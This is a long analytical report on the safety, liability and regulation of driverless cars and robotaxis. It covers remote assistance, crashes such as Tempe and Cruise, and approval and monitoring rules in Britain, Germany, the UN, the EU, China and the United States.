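In Tempe, an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to react, according to the NTSB. That should have been enough time, since drivers took over in 1.14 seconds on average in reports from four manufacturers that Liang and colleagues cite, though such reports omit drivers who did not take over at all. The Tempe operator was streaming a television show. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds straight.

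Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors said they rarely looked at the recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, leaving the remaining operator to make notes on a tablet as well as watch the road. After the crash, Uber brought back the second person, installed a camera system that raised an alarm if the operator looked away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift.

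The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors. It called her distraction a typical effect of the complacency that reliable automation produces. That probably explains only part of it, because she was already streaming the show before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during a dull drive. But a company that expects operators to become complacent must also plan for some to break the rules, and Uber had the means to catch her.

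### Seventy assistants for three thousand cars

Driverless taxis have no operator on board who could become distracted, and they rely on remote staff for help. Companies published little about this work until February 2026, when Senator Edward J. Markey's office questioned seven of them. At a Senate hearing that month, Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed that some of its remote staff worked overseas.

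Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only a separate US team that responds to crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car. An assistant in Manila who sees a car blocking a fire engine would presumably have to refer the problem to that team.

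Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that lets remote staff drive its taxis directly, as SOFX's *AV Companies Hid Their Human Backstop From the Public, Senate Report Finds* (2026) explains. Connection delay matters much more when staff drive remotely. At 25 mph, a car travels 5.6 metres during a half-second delay, so it would be that much closer to a child by the time a remote driver braked. The same delay hardly matters when an assistant only gives guidance to a stopped car. The companies nevertheless reported different limits on delay, and each apparently chose its own.

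A ratio of one assistant to 43 cars is not alarming in itself. The remote-assistance stops that Hubbard counted in California work out at about 73 an hour, roughly one an hour for each of the 70 assistants, though they also serve other states. The ratio becomes a problem when many cars stop together, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. The last car in the queue then waits for roughly

number of cars × minutes per call ÷ number of assistants.

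If 1,000 cars call at once and each call takes a minute, the last car waits about 14 minutes. If each call takes five minutes, perhaps because the assistant has to talk to a police officer, the wait is over an hour. Sharing staff between cities shortens these queues when only one city is in trouble, since assistants elsewhere are free to help, but not when a software fault stops cars everywhere on the same day.

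California's rules of April 2026 require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Companies can meet this requirement with a separate telephone line, but a quick answer will not clear the street unless the person answering can also get the car moved. None of the seven companies told Senator Markey how often its staff intervene. His office plans a bill that would set standards for where staff are located, their qualifications and the connection delay, and would require regular reports. The reports would be the most useful part, especially if they covered the longest waits as well as the average.

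Remote assistants have one advantage over Uber's operator, which is that a car that stops before it asks for help gives them some time. Bainbridge found that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. But remote assistants haven't seen what happened in the minutes before the stop, so an assistant who sees an empty junction may not know that a police officer has just told the car to wait.

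### Can a machine leave nobody to blame?

If an assistant approves a bad path, or the software chooses one unaided, somebody may be hurt though nobody intended or expected it. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. Neither the makers nor the users of a machine that learns can fully predict what it will do, so it causes some harm for which nobody is fairly responsible.

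A network that has learned to treat a closed ramp as open fits this description well, since no engineer wrote that rule. But the argument sets the standard of knowledge too high. A company can know that its software will make mistakes without foreseeing each one, just as the owner of a large dog can be responsible for a bite without having predicted whom the dog would bite. The company decides where the cars go, watches how they perform and can withdraw them. Sven Nyholm argued similarly in 2018 that responsibility should fall on those who supervise automated cars and can update them. His view also fits the tracing condition, if someone in the company understands the system's limits.

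In a 2015 article, Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin distinguished paying for a crash from being to blame for it. Everyone who uses an automated car exposes others to a small risk, and whose car crashes is largely a matter of luck. They suggested that users could share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, which would compensate victims even when nobody had done anything wrong.

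Insurance cannot provide someone to blame, though. John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that people want to punish someone who deserves it, and that a robot's victims may find no such person. This part of the gap is harder to close. When engineers have been careful and a car still kills someone, it may be right that nobody goes to prison, even if the family finds that unsatisfying.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish feared that people would blame the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the failure, and this protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

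The aftermath of the Tempe crash resembles Elish's account. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Another office charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The operator had far more control than Elish's argument requires, since she could have watched the road and chose not to. But she had no say in the one-second delay, the disabled Volvo brakes or the smaller crew. Uber did pay a settlement to Herzberg's husband and daughter.

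Remote assistants could become the next crumple zone, the people who take the blame when the system fails. An assistant who answers dozens of calls a shift from short video clips will sometimes be wrong. The company could describe the result as human error, even though it decides the number of calls, the picture quality and the time allowed for an answer.

### Laws that name someone in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible. An authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the car drives. If nobody aboard has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with breakdowns. Anyone who does have to be ready is called a user-in-charge, and the Act protects them from prosecution for how the car drives itself, so the authorities pursue the company if the car runs a red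 light.

The protection ends when the car has asked the user to take over and the time allowed has run out. Users also remain responsible for matters such as insuring the car. The law is much fairer than Uber's arrangement because it does not expect the user to spot a mistake the car has missed. However, some of the slow but blameless drivers in the takeover experiments would lose their protection before they had understood the road.

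An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, governs compensation in Britain. If an insured car causes an injury while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the software company. The victim has to show that the car caused the injury but doesn't have to identify the software fault. The insurer can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame. The government expects the full scheme under the 2024 Act to start in the second half of 2027.

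Germany's 2021 law requires a technical supervisor for each driverless car. This person, usually elsewhere, can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or switch off the automated driving. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously, and the car must reach a minimal risk condition without waiting for an answer. Naming an individual could invite the scapegoating that Elish describes. German law reduces that danger by making the car's keeper, normally the fleet company, liable for injuries even without fault, and by requiring insurance that covers the supervisor. Compensation for injuries without proof of fault is capped at €10 million per accident, twice the cap for an ordinary car.

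California had a more basic problem, because its police wrote traffic tickets to drivers. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and found nobody to cite. Since July 2026, the police have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance, which it must report to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no automatic fine and does not compensate anyone the car has hurt. It is more useful as a record, because repeated notices for the same manoeuvre point to a fault in the software. Even a hundred fines would cost a large company almost nothing.

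### Suing the manufacturer

Someone injured by a driverless taxi in the United States generally has to sue for negligence or under product liability law. A product liability claim requires proof that a defect in the car's design, manufacture or warnings caused the injury. For a design defect, many courts ask what safer design was available. Answering that for a neural network takes expert witnesses and access to the company's data, so a lawyer may turn down a broken-wrist case that would be easy to win against a human driver.

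The best-known recent verdict concerned driver assistance, not a driverless car. In 2019, a Tesla Model S reached the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, while on Autopilot, a Level 2 system that requires the driver to watch the road. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car went through the junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

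In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault because he had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. The trial judge let the verdict stand, and Tesla appealed.

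The verdict shows that a jury may hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when a human driver was plainly careless. It does not settle how a court would treat a driverless taxi, which has no driver to take two-thirds of the responsibility. The case also depended partly on crash data that Tesla said it could not find and that an expert for the plaintiffs recovered from the car's computer.

### What Cruise left out

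Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost its business after a crash on 2 October 2023. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but struck her. The taxi's software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and pulled the car over towards the kerb to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her about 20 feet underneath.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings with officials, they relied on a video of the crash to show what had happened and did not mention that the car had moved again. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing that part, according to a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate. The company's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. On 24 October, California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe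 and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

Cruise paid about $2.1 million in government fines and settlements: $1.5 million to settle with NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report, and $112,500 to settle with California's utilities commission. It reportedly paid the injured woman more, between $8 million and $12 million. Losing its permit and the trust of officials hurt the company more than these payments. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM also blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash was not the only reason.

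A regulator can forgive a software fault that a company reports at once, because it can check the correction. If it cannot believe the company's account, it has much less evidence to use, because so much of the evidence about these cars comes from their makers. Britain's 2024 Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false safety information. The offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

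### Whom an injured person can claim against

If a car injures a blameless cyclist while driving itself, the cyclist's legal position depends heavily on where it happens and what kind of car is involved.

| Situation | Who pays | What the cyclist has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car in Britain | The car's insurer | That the car caused the injury while driving itself | Whether the car or its user was driving at that moment |
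| Driverless car in Germany | The keeper, through its insurer | That the injury arose from the car's operation | The ceiling on compensation without proof of fault |
| Driverless taxi in California | The company, which must have at least $5 million in insurance or other security | Negligence or a defect | The cost of proving it, unless the company settles |
| Car with driver assistance in the United States | The driver, and perhaps the manufacturer | The driver's carelessness, and a defect for any claim against the manufacturer | A driver with little insurance, and a long dispute over who was to blame |

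The British and German arrangements serve the cyclist best, because the cyclist is paid before the companies argue about the software. In California, the cyclist can at least sue a solvent company, which usually built, owned and operated the car and so cannot easily blame anyone else. That advantage will shrink if more fleets divide the work, as Waymo and Lyft do in Nashville, because the company that cleans the sensors and the company that wrote the software could blame each other.

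An injured cyclist will find it harder everywhere to claim against a driverless car company if its car never touched them. If a human driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits the cyclist, the obvious claim is against that driver. To claim against the taxi company as well, the cyclist would have to show why the taxi had stopped, how long it had stood there and whether a remote assistant could have moved it sooner. The company holds the recordings needed to show this, so the claim may depend on a court order to hand them over before the company deletes them.

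## What must be proved to regulators before and after approval?

An injured cyclist may need a court order to see a taxi company's recordings, but a regulator can make access to them a condition of permission to operate. How much the regulator can demand depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. In Britain and the European Union, a company must satisfy an authority before it can put a driverless car into full commercial use. Under American federal law, the company certifies its own vehicles, and officials must identify a defect before they can force the company to fix it.

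When evidence is thin, the outcome can depend on whether the company must prove safety or the authority must prove danger. Suppose a company has sent its cars past 30 different freeway closures without a mistake. That record rules out only the possibility that the cars would enter more than about one closure in ten. On this evidence, an authority that requires proof of safety would keep the cars off freeways, while one that has to prove danger would have no grounds to act.

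### The United Nations rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum where governments agree on vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the result as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The two texts have largely the same technical content but different legal effects.

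Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member should start the process of adopting all or part of such a regulation into its own law, or give written reasons if it decides it cannot. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, adds that countries may keep stricter rules. The firm thinks the United States almost certainly won't adopt the text.

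Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include Britain, Japan and the countries of the European Union. A manufacturer that obtains approval from one member's authority can use it in the other countries that apply the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs reproduces an exchange in which Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also covered those that only receive approvals from abroad. Britain's representative replied that they covered only the authority granting the approval. The safety of a cyclist in Zurich may therefore depend on how carefully an authority in another country examined the evidence, and a manufacturer has some reason to apply to the least demanding authority.

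Regulation 185 cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object, and the regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that it would enter into force in about a month, which is sooner than the treaty procedure allows.

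Neither text sets a maximum crash rate. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments* (2026).

A safety management system is the set of procedures by which a manufacturer develops, releases, monitors and corrects its cars. Independent auditors have to review it periodically. They might ask who can block a software release, or how a report of a car in a closed lane reaches the engineers. Uber would have struggled to answer such questions in 2018, when its supervisors rarely looked at the recordings of its safety drivers. But a company with excellent procedures can still build a car that mistakes floodwater for road.

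In the safety case for the car itself, the manufacturer describes the operational design domain, including its geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and traffic. It then argues from evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk in that domain. The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Under an amendment submitted for the June vote and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer must also document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. An authority can demand demonstrations or further tests, so it does not have to accept the company's choice of evidence.

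The duties in dangerous situations are general. Sidley quotes provisions requiring the system to drive without causing a collision, to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, and to try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid. These cover a flood or a police cordon but don't specify a response to either. The manufacturer has to work out which sudden changes its cars will meet, and a reviewer has to notice any the manufacturer has missed.

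The rules distinguish features that rely on a fallback user, a person who must take over on request, from features that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the software supplier AUTOCRYPT, a car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" (the UN's term for a minimal risk condition) if its fallback user is absent or fails to respond. A driverless taxi has no fallback user, so if fog takes it outside its operational design domain, it must reach that condition on its own.

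Where the car stops also matters. In April, SAE International pointed out that the draft did not require a report when a car reached this condition in an unsafe place, or when it came into conflict with other traffic while stopping (GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal). On SAE's reading, a robotaxi that stalled across a fire station's exit could count as having stopped successfully. In September, Britain was still raising questions about what manufacturers should record and report after such stops, according to GlobalAutoRegs's list of papers for an October meeting.

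### Monitoring after approval

According to Connected Automated Driving, once the cars are in use, manufacturers must report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities and use what they learn to revise their hazard analysis. Each car must also carry a data store for investigators. An amendment proposed in May, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, specified recording images for 7 seconds before and 7 seconds after the triggering event.

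A seven-second recording is long enough to study a braking failure but may be too short for a collision at roadworks. A car travelling at 65 mph covers about 200 metres in that time. If the first warning sign is placed 800 metres before the cones, the car passes it about 28 seconds before reaching them, so the recording would not show whether the sign was standing. California's vehicle code requires driverless cars to keep sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, which would just include the sign. Companies may keep much longer recordings, but the legal minimum matters most when a company is reluctant to share them.

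A car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything might not trigger a recording. Recommendations for the data store, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, included a time-stamped record whenever a car leaves its operational design domain, but this helps only if the car detects that it has left.

Crash reports are also a slow way to discover that an update has made a fleet worse, so UN experts are considering indicators of danger that do not depend on a crash. In October, the European Commission presented a test of such indicators on recordings of American driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. When a crash was compared with a random stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, and the time to collision did so 83.2% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time.

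Near misses are useful because they are common. Suppose a fleet averages two serious crashes and 400 near misses a month, and a faulty update doubles both. The fleet would then average four crashes a month, but a fleet without the fault would still have four or more in 14% of months by chance. A rise from 400 near misses to 800 would be unmistakable.

However, neither indicator would reveal a car driving down an empty closed lane, because there is nothing near it to hit. A regulator that wants early warning of trouble at roadworks has to require companies to count how often their cars enter closed lanes and how often they handle closures correctly.

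The UN experts have postponed rules for some of the past year's problems. The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers prepare an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, like the one in Wuhan (GlobalAutoRegs lists this among the candidate amendments). Britain has suggested considering requirements for what a car does when it does not receive the remote support it expects, as happened to some Waymo cars in San Francisco's power cut. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, rightly calls the regulations a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

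### Britain's Act and its ten draft principles

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car needs both UN-style vehicle approval and authorisation as self-driving from the transport secretary, who must decide that it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Once it is on the road, officials can demand safety data and penalise the company, and independent inspectors can investigate incidents. The secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

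The secretary must have "particular regard" to a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a car is safe. The Department for Transport opened a consultation on ten draft principles on 17 June 2026 and does not appear to have published a final text since. Half of the draft principles apply directly to sudden changes. The table pairs each of these with an American or Chinese incident that it would cover.

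| Draft principle | What it includes | Incident of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | Obeying temporary restrictions such as roadworks and diversions | Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes |
| 2. Maintain control at all times | Driving smoothly, safely and stably during unexpected events and in rapidly changing conditions | A Cruise taxi pulled over after a collision and dragged a pedestrian |
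| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Recognising the conditions and keeping safe margins | A Waymo slowed down for floodwater, then drove into it |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Detecting and safely following the instructions of emergency services and other authorised officials | A Waymo moved off after traffic hid the officer who had stopped it |
| 9. Operate only within design limits | Recognising those limits, and having a strategy when the car may exceed them | A malfunction left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the road in Wuhan |

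The remaining principles concern anticipating hazards (3), behaving predictably (5), improving safety for every group (6), interacting safely with other road users (7) and suiting the place where the cars will run (10).

A principle about weather is too vague to justify failing a car, but an assessor can turn it into a measurable test. Stopping distance under steady braking is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. If standing water cuts the available deceleration from 5 to 3.2 metres per second squared, a car that drives at 30 mph on a dry street has to slow to 24 mph to stop in the same 18 metres, and an assessor could check whether it does. The draft contains no such figures, so much will depend on the tests that officials write.

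Principle 9 requires a car to recognise a limit before reaching it, so a car that detects deep water only after entering it does not comply. The principle also covers the system's ability to drive, so a company could not satisfy it merely by drawing a boundary on a map.

Under Principle 10, any comparison with human drivers must come from comparable places and circumstances, and must sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey traffic rules. Waymo's published reductions compare its cars with all drivers in American cities, including drunk ones, so they would not meet this condition by themselves. They are reasonable grounds for opening a route to approval, but Waymo would still need British evidence to gain approval.

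The department left several matters out of the principles, including software updates, cooperation with investigators, learning from incidents and whether a company can explain its cars' decisions. It considers other parts of the scheme better suited to them. For example, it could make regular updates and the sharing of lessons conditions of authorisation. This division is sensible, but the department has yet to consult on the details of authorisation. It is therefore too early to say whether the British scheme would have caught a fault like the one that a software update introduced into how Waymo's cars responded to school buses.

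### Self-certification and its limits in the United States

American manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA can check them afterwards. No federal standard covers automated driving, so the maker of a driverless car must certify that the car's lights and airbags comply, but not that the car can recognise a red light or a closed road.

NHTSA's main power comes later, through recalls. Waymo's recalls show that a recall can change an entire fleet within days. But the agency does not approve a remedy before the company installs it. Waymo decided for itself when its June software was ready for the freeways.

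NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that the agency was preparing safety requirements for how driverless cars behave, according to The Insider, a Russian-language news site. The agency will first ask the public and the industry which behavioural competencies a car needs, and develop tests for them. Morrison wants objective standards so that manufacturers can be confident whether their cars comply, and expects to complete them before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. He also said that emergency crews do not bring extra people to move cars, and that he wants to make clear that blocking those crews is unacceptable.

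NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until 31 July 2027. The proposed chapters include work zones, emergency responders, remote assistance, safety cases and behavioural competencies. These cover nearly every weakness that appeared in 2026, but companies can legally ignore the guidance. Binding tests may be two years away, and until then public officials will have to judge a rapidly growing fleet without them.

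At the same time, the agency is removing requirements written for human drivers. In June, it proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in cars that humans cannot drive, which would help Tesla sell its Cybercab. This need not make the cars less safe, since passengers could not reach the pedal anyway. But it would make approval easier for vehicles that depend entirely on software before any federal test of that software exists.

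Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) in February 2026, and it was still a bill when Sidley described it in March. It would expand NHTSA's authority over automated driving and aims to replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework. A single national standard would spare companies from preparing different evidence for each state. But if Congress removed the states' powers before NHTSA had its own tests, there could be a period when nobody had to approve how a car drives.

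### California's permits

California regulates driverless cars by controlling access to its roads. A company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to offer the cars to the public. It also needs permission from the state's utilities commission before it can carry paying passengers. An applicant has to describe its operational design domain and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it, so even here the state relies heavily on what the company reports about its own cars.

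The state's April 2026 rules allow the department to impose targeted restrictions, such as limits on where or how fast the cars may drive, without suspending the whole service. Regulators could already do this less formally. In August 2023, the department asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet while it investigated several crashes, and Cruise agreed. Two months later, the department suspended the company's driverless permits. In November 2026, it barred Waymo from freeways but left the rest of the service running.

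Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how a full suspension would have affected the number of injury crashes. Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September, which would produce about 22 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate. Nearly half of those miles had no rider, so human drivers might have replaced only some 17 million of them. At the average human rate in Waymo's benchmark, those drivers would have had about 65 injury crashes. A three-month suspension could therefore have caused around 40 more injury crashes than it prevented, if Waymo's benchmark is right. This gives a regulator a strong reason to wait if it can act only by closing the whole service. Being able to impose targeted restrictions largely removes that reason.

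A regulator that restricts driverless cars only where a fault appeared may miss the same fault elsewhere. A car that misreads cones on a freeway ramp may also misread them on a city street, where the lower speed makes the mistake less dangerous but workers may be standing closer to traffic. A regulator that restricts driving on one type of road should also require evidence from the others.

### The European Union and China

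The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) has set the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles since August 2022. The latest consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. According to the introduction on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules cover the manufacturer's safety management system, the traffic scenarios used to assess its safety concept, and the results of its validation, including virtual tests. The manufacturer must also report data from cars in use to the approval authority. Member states still control where and how driverless services run on their roads, so a company with European approval may also need a city's permission.

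China published a compulsory national standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. Chinese officials told the UN group that the standard builds on the UN draft but adds detailed provisions. On emergency stops, for example, GlobalAutoRegs reports that a Level 4 car must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is, and turn on its hazard lights. An inspector can check whether each car does this, but a hundred cars that comply individually could still block a city's traffic together.

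### How the systems compare

| Rules | Who has to prove what | Evidence before approval | Who checks it | Reports afterwards | How permission narrows or ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, once in force | The manufacturer shows that the car has no unreasonable risk | Safety management audit, safety case, simulation, track and road tests | The authority that grants approval | Critical and significant occurrences | The authority can withdraw approval |
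| Britain, once the full scheme starts | The company shows that the car drives safely and legally | Vehicle approval, then evidence on the safety principles | Approval officials and the transport secretary | Safety data from companies, and a yearly government report | The secretary can vary, suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| European Union | The manufacturer shows that its safety concept works | Safety management, scenarios and validation results | A national approval authority | Specified data from cars in use | Authorities can withdraw approval, and member states control local services |
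| United States, federal | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle, and NHTSA has to identify a defect | Compliance with general vehicle standards, none of them on automated driving | The manufacturer first, NHTSA afterwards | Crashes that meet the reporting threshold | Recall |
| California | The company shows that it qualifies for each permit | Testing, a described operating domain and the company's certifications | The DMV and the utilities commission | Crashes, police notices and trip data | The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke permits |

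Strict approval requirements are of limited use if officials hesitate to act on what happens later, so the system with the strictest requirements in this table does not necessarily protect people best. California's application relies on company certifications, but its officials have already used their power to keep cars off a road. Britain's framework is more thorough on paper, but the scheme has not begun, so the power to withdraw a full authorisation is untested.

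### Flexible arguments or fixed tests

Federal law pushes NHTSA towards tests with a definite pass mark, because American vehicle standards must be specific and objective. With such tests, a small company knows what it has to prepare, and an official cannot relax the standard for a favoured manufacturer without someone noticing. A track test works the same way for any design, including a single large neural network that turns sensor data directly into a path. Japan has warned the UN group that the decisions of such networks are hard to inspect and reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of a crash. A safety case for a car that uses one can contain extensive evidence of how well the car drives without explaining much about why it drives that way.

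A short test can miss a serious fault. Suppose NHTSA required a car to encounter 20 work-zone closures without wrongly entering any. A car that wrongly entered 1% of closures would pass 82% of the time. If its maker ran 4,000 such cars, each encountering one closure a day, they would wrongly enter an average of 40 closures a day.

A safety case can address this by including thousands of simulated closures, records from the roads the company intends to use, and a plan for stopping repeated failures. It can also account for the differences between a taxi in Phoenix and a bus in Stirling. But the result depends on the reviewer's skill and independence. Two authorities could read the same case and reach different decisions, with no number to settle the disagreement.

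The UN texts already show this difficulty. In September, Britain identified requirements in Regulation 185 that had no specific provisions for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement. In feedback on draft approval rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) welcomed a requirement for cars to anticipate hazards, but objected that the assessment did not explicitly cover it. It also considered an audit insufficient to show that a car could follow another country's traffic laws, and wanted tests on that country's roads. A November 2026 guidance document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, should help authorities apply the rules more consistently.

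Software updates make the choice harder. The Netherlands has proposed regulating artificial intelligence in cars through the manufacturer's procedures for data, testing and changes, which would avoid new approval for each updated model and let a company correct faults quickly. But Waymo's school-bus fault came from an ordinary release, and good procedures would have to catch that sort of interaction before an update reaches the road. Another paper before the UN's experts, in a collection kept by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained network as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment. Regulators could reasonably take that stricter approach to changes that affect how a car responds to people or closed roads, and allow lighter checks elsewhere. To tell which changes need the stricter approach, they would have to rely on the car's behaviour in repeated tests rather than on what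 the engineers meant to change.

Requiring both fixed tests and safety cases would serve the public better than requiring either alone, provided that passing and failing have different consequences. A car that entered one closure in five would fail the 20-closure test 99% of the time, so a failure is strong evidence of a weakness and should block approval even if the safety case is persuasive. A pass is much weaker evidence of safety, and should only entitle the company to have regulators consider its safety case.

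### What the public should be able to see

The public depends on regulators to read most of this evidence, but needs to see some of it to judge the regulators. Companies object that publication could help competitors, expose security weaknesses or reveal who was riding in a car. There is a good case for withholding source code, sensor designs, passenger video and secret test scenarios.

These reasons do not justify withholding mileage. A competitor cannot reconstruct a fleet's software from how far it drove on freeways, but without that figure outsiders cannot calculate a crash or incursion rate, as Teoh and colleagues found with Waymo's American competitors. NHTSA's crash-reporting order also lets companies claim confidentiality for crash descriptions, and Tesla has used this to withhold its own. A summary without technical details would protect the design and still let researchers tell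 a scrape in a car park from a collision with a cyclist.

Secrecy can also keep safety information from other companies. If one company learns that its cars misread a certain arrangement of cones, every other company has reason to test the same arrangement. The UN group has set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios, which is scheduled to first meet on 17 December 2026. Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have also pointed out that if an authority approved the automated driving system separately from the vehicle, the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker, and it could be unclear which of them was legally responsible.

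Publishing safety cases in full might make engineers less willing to record doubts about their own system, and a safety case without those doubts is of little use to a reviewer. Regulators can reduce this risk by keeping internal discussions confidential and publishing the conclusions. For each approved service, they could release the operating limits, the main claims in the safety case, the unresolved hazards, and regular counts of miles, crashes, incursions and blocked roads. Residents could then see which risks an official had accepted on their behalf.

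The public also needs this information soon enough to use it. When Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026, the number of incursions into closed lanes did not become public for about four weeks. A short notice at the time, saying that cars had entered closed lanes and how often, would have revealed nothing useful to a competitor, and road crews could have used it that night to decide where to park a barrier truck.
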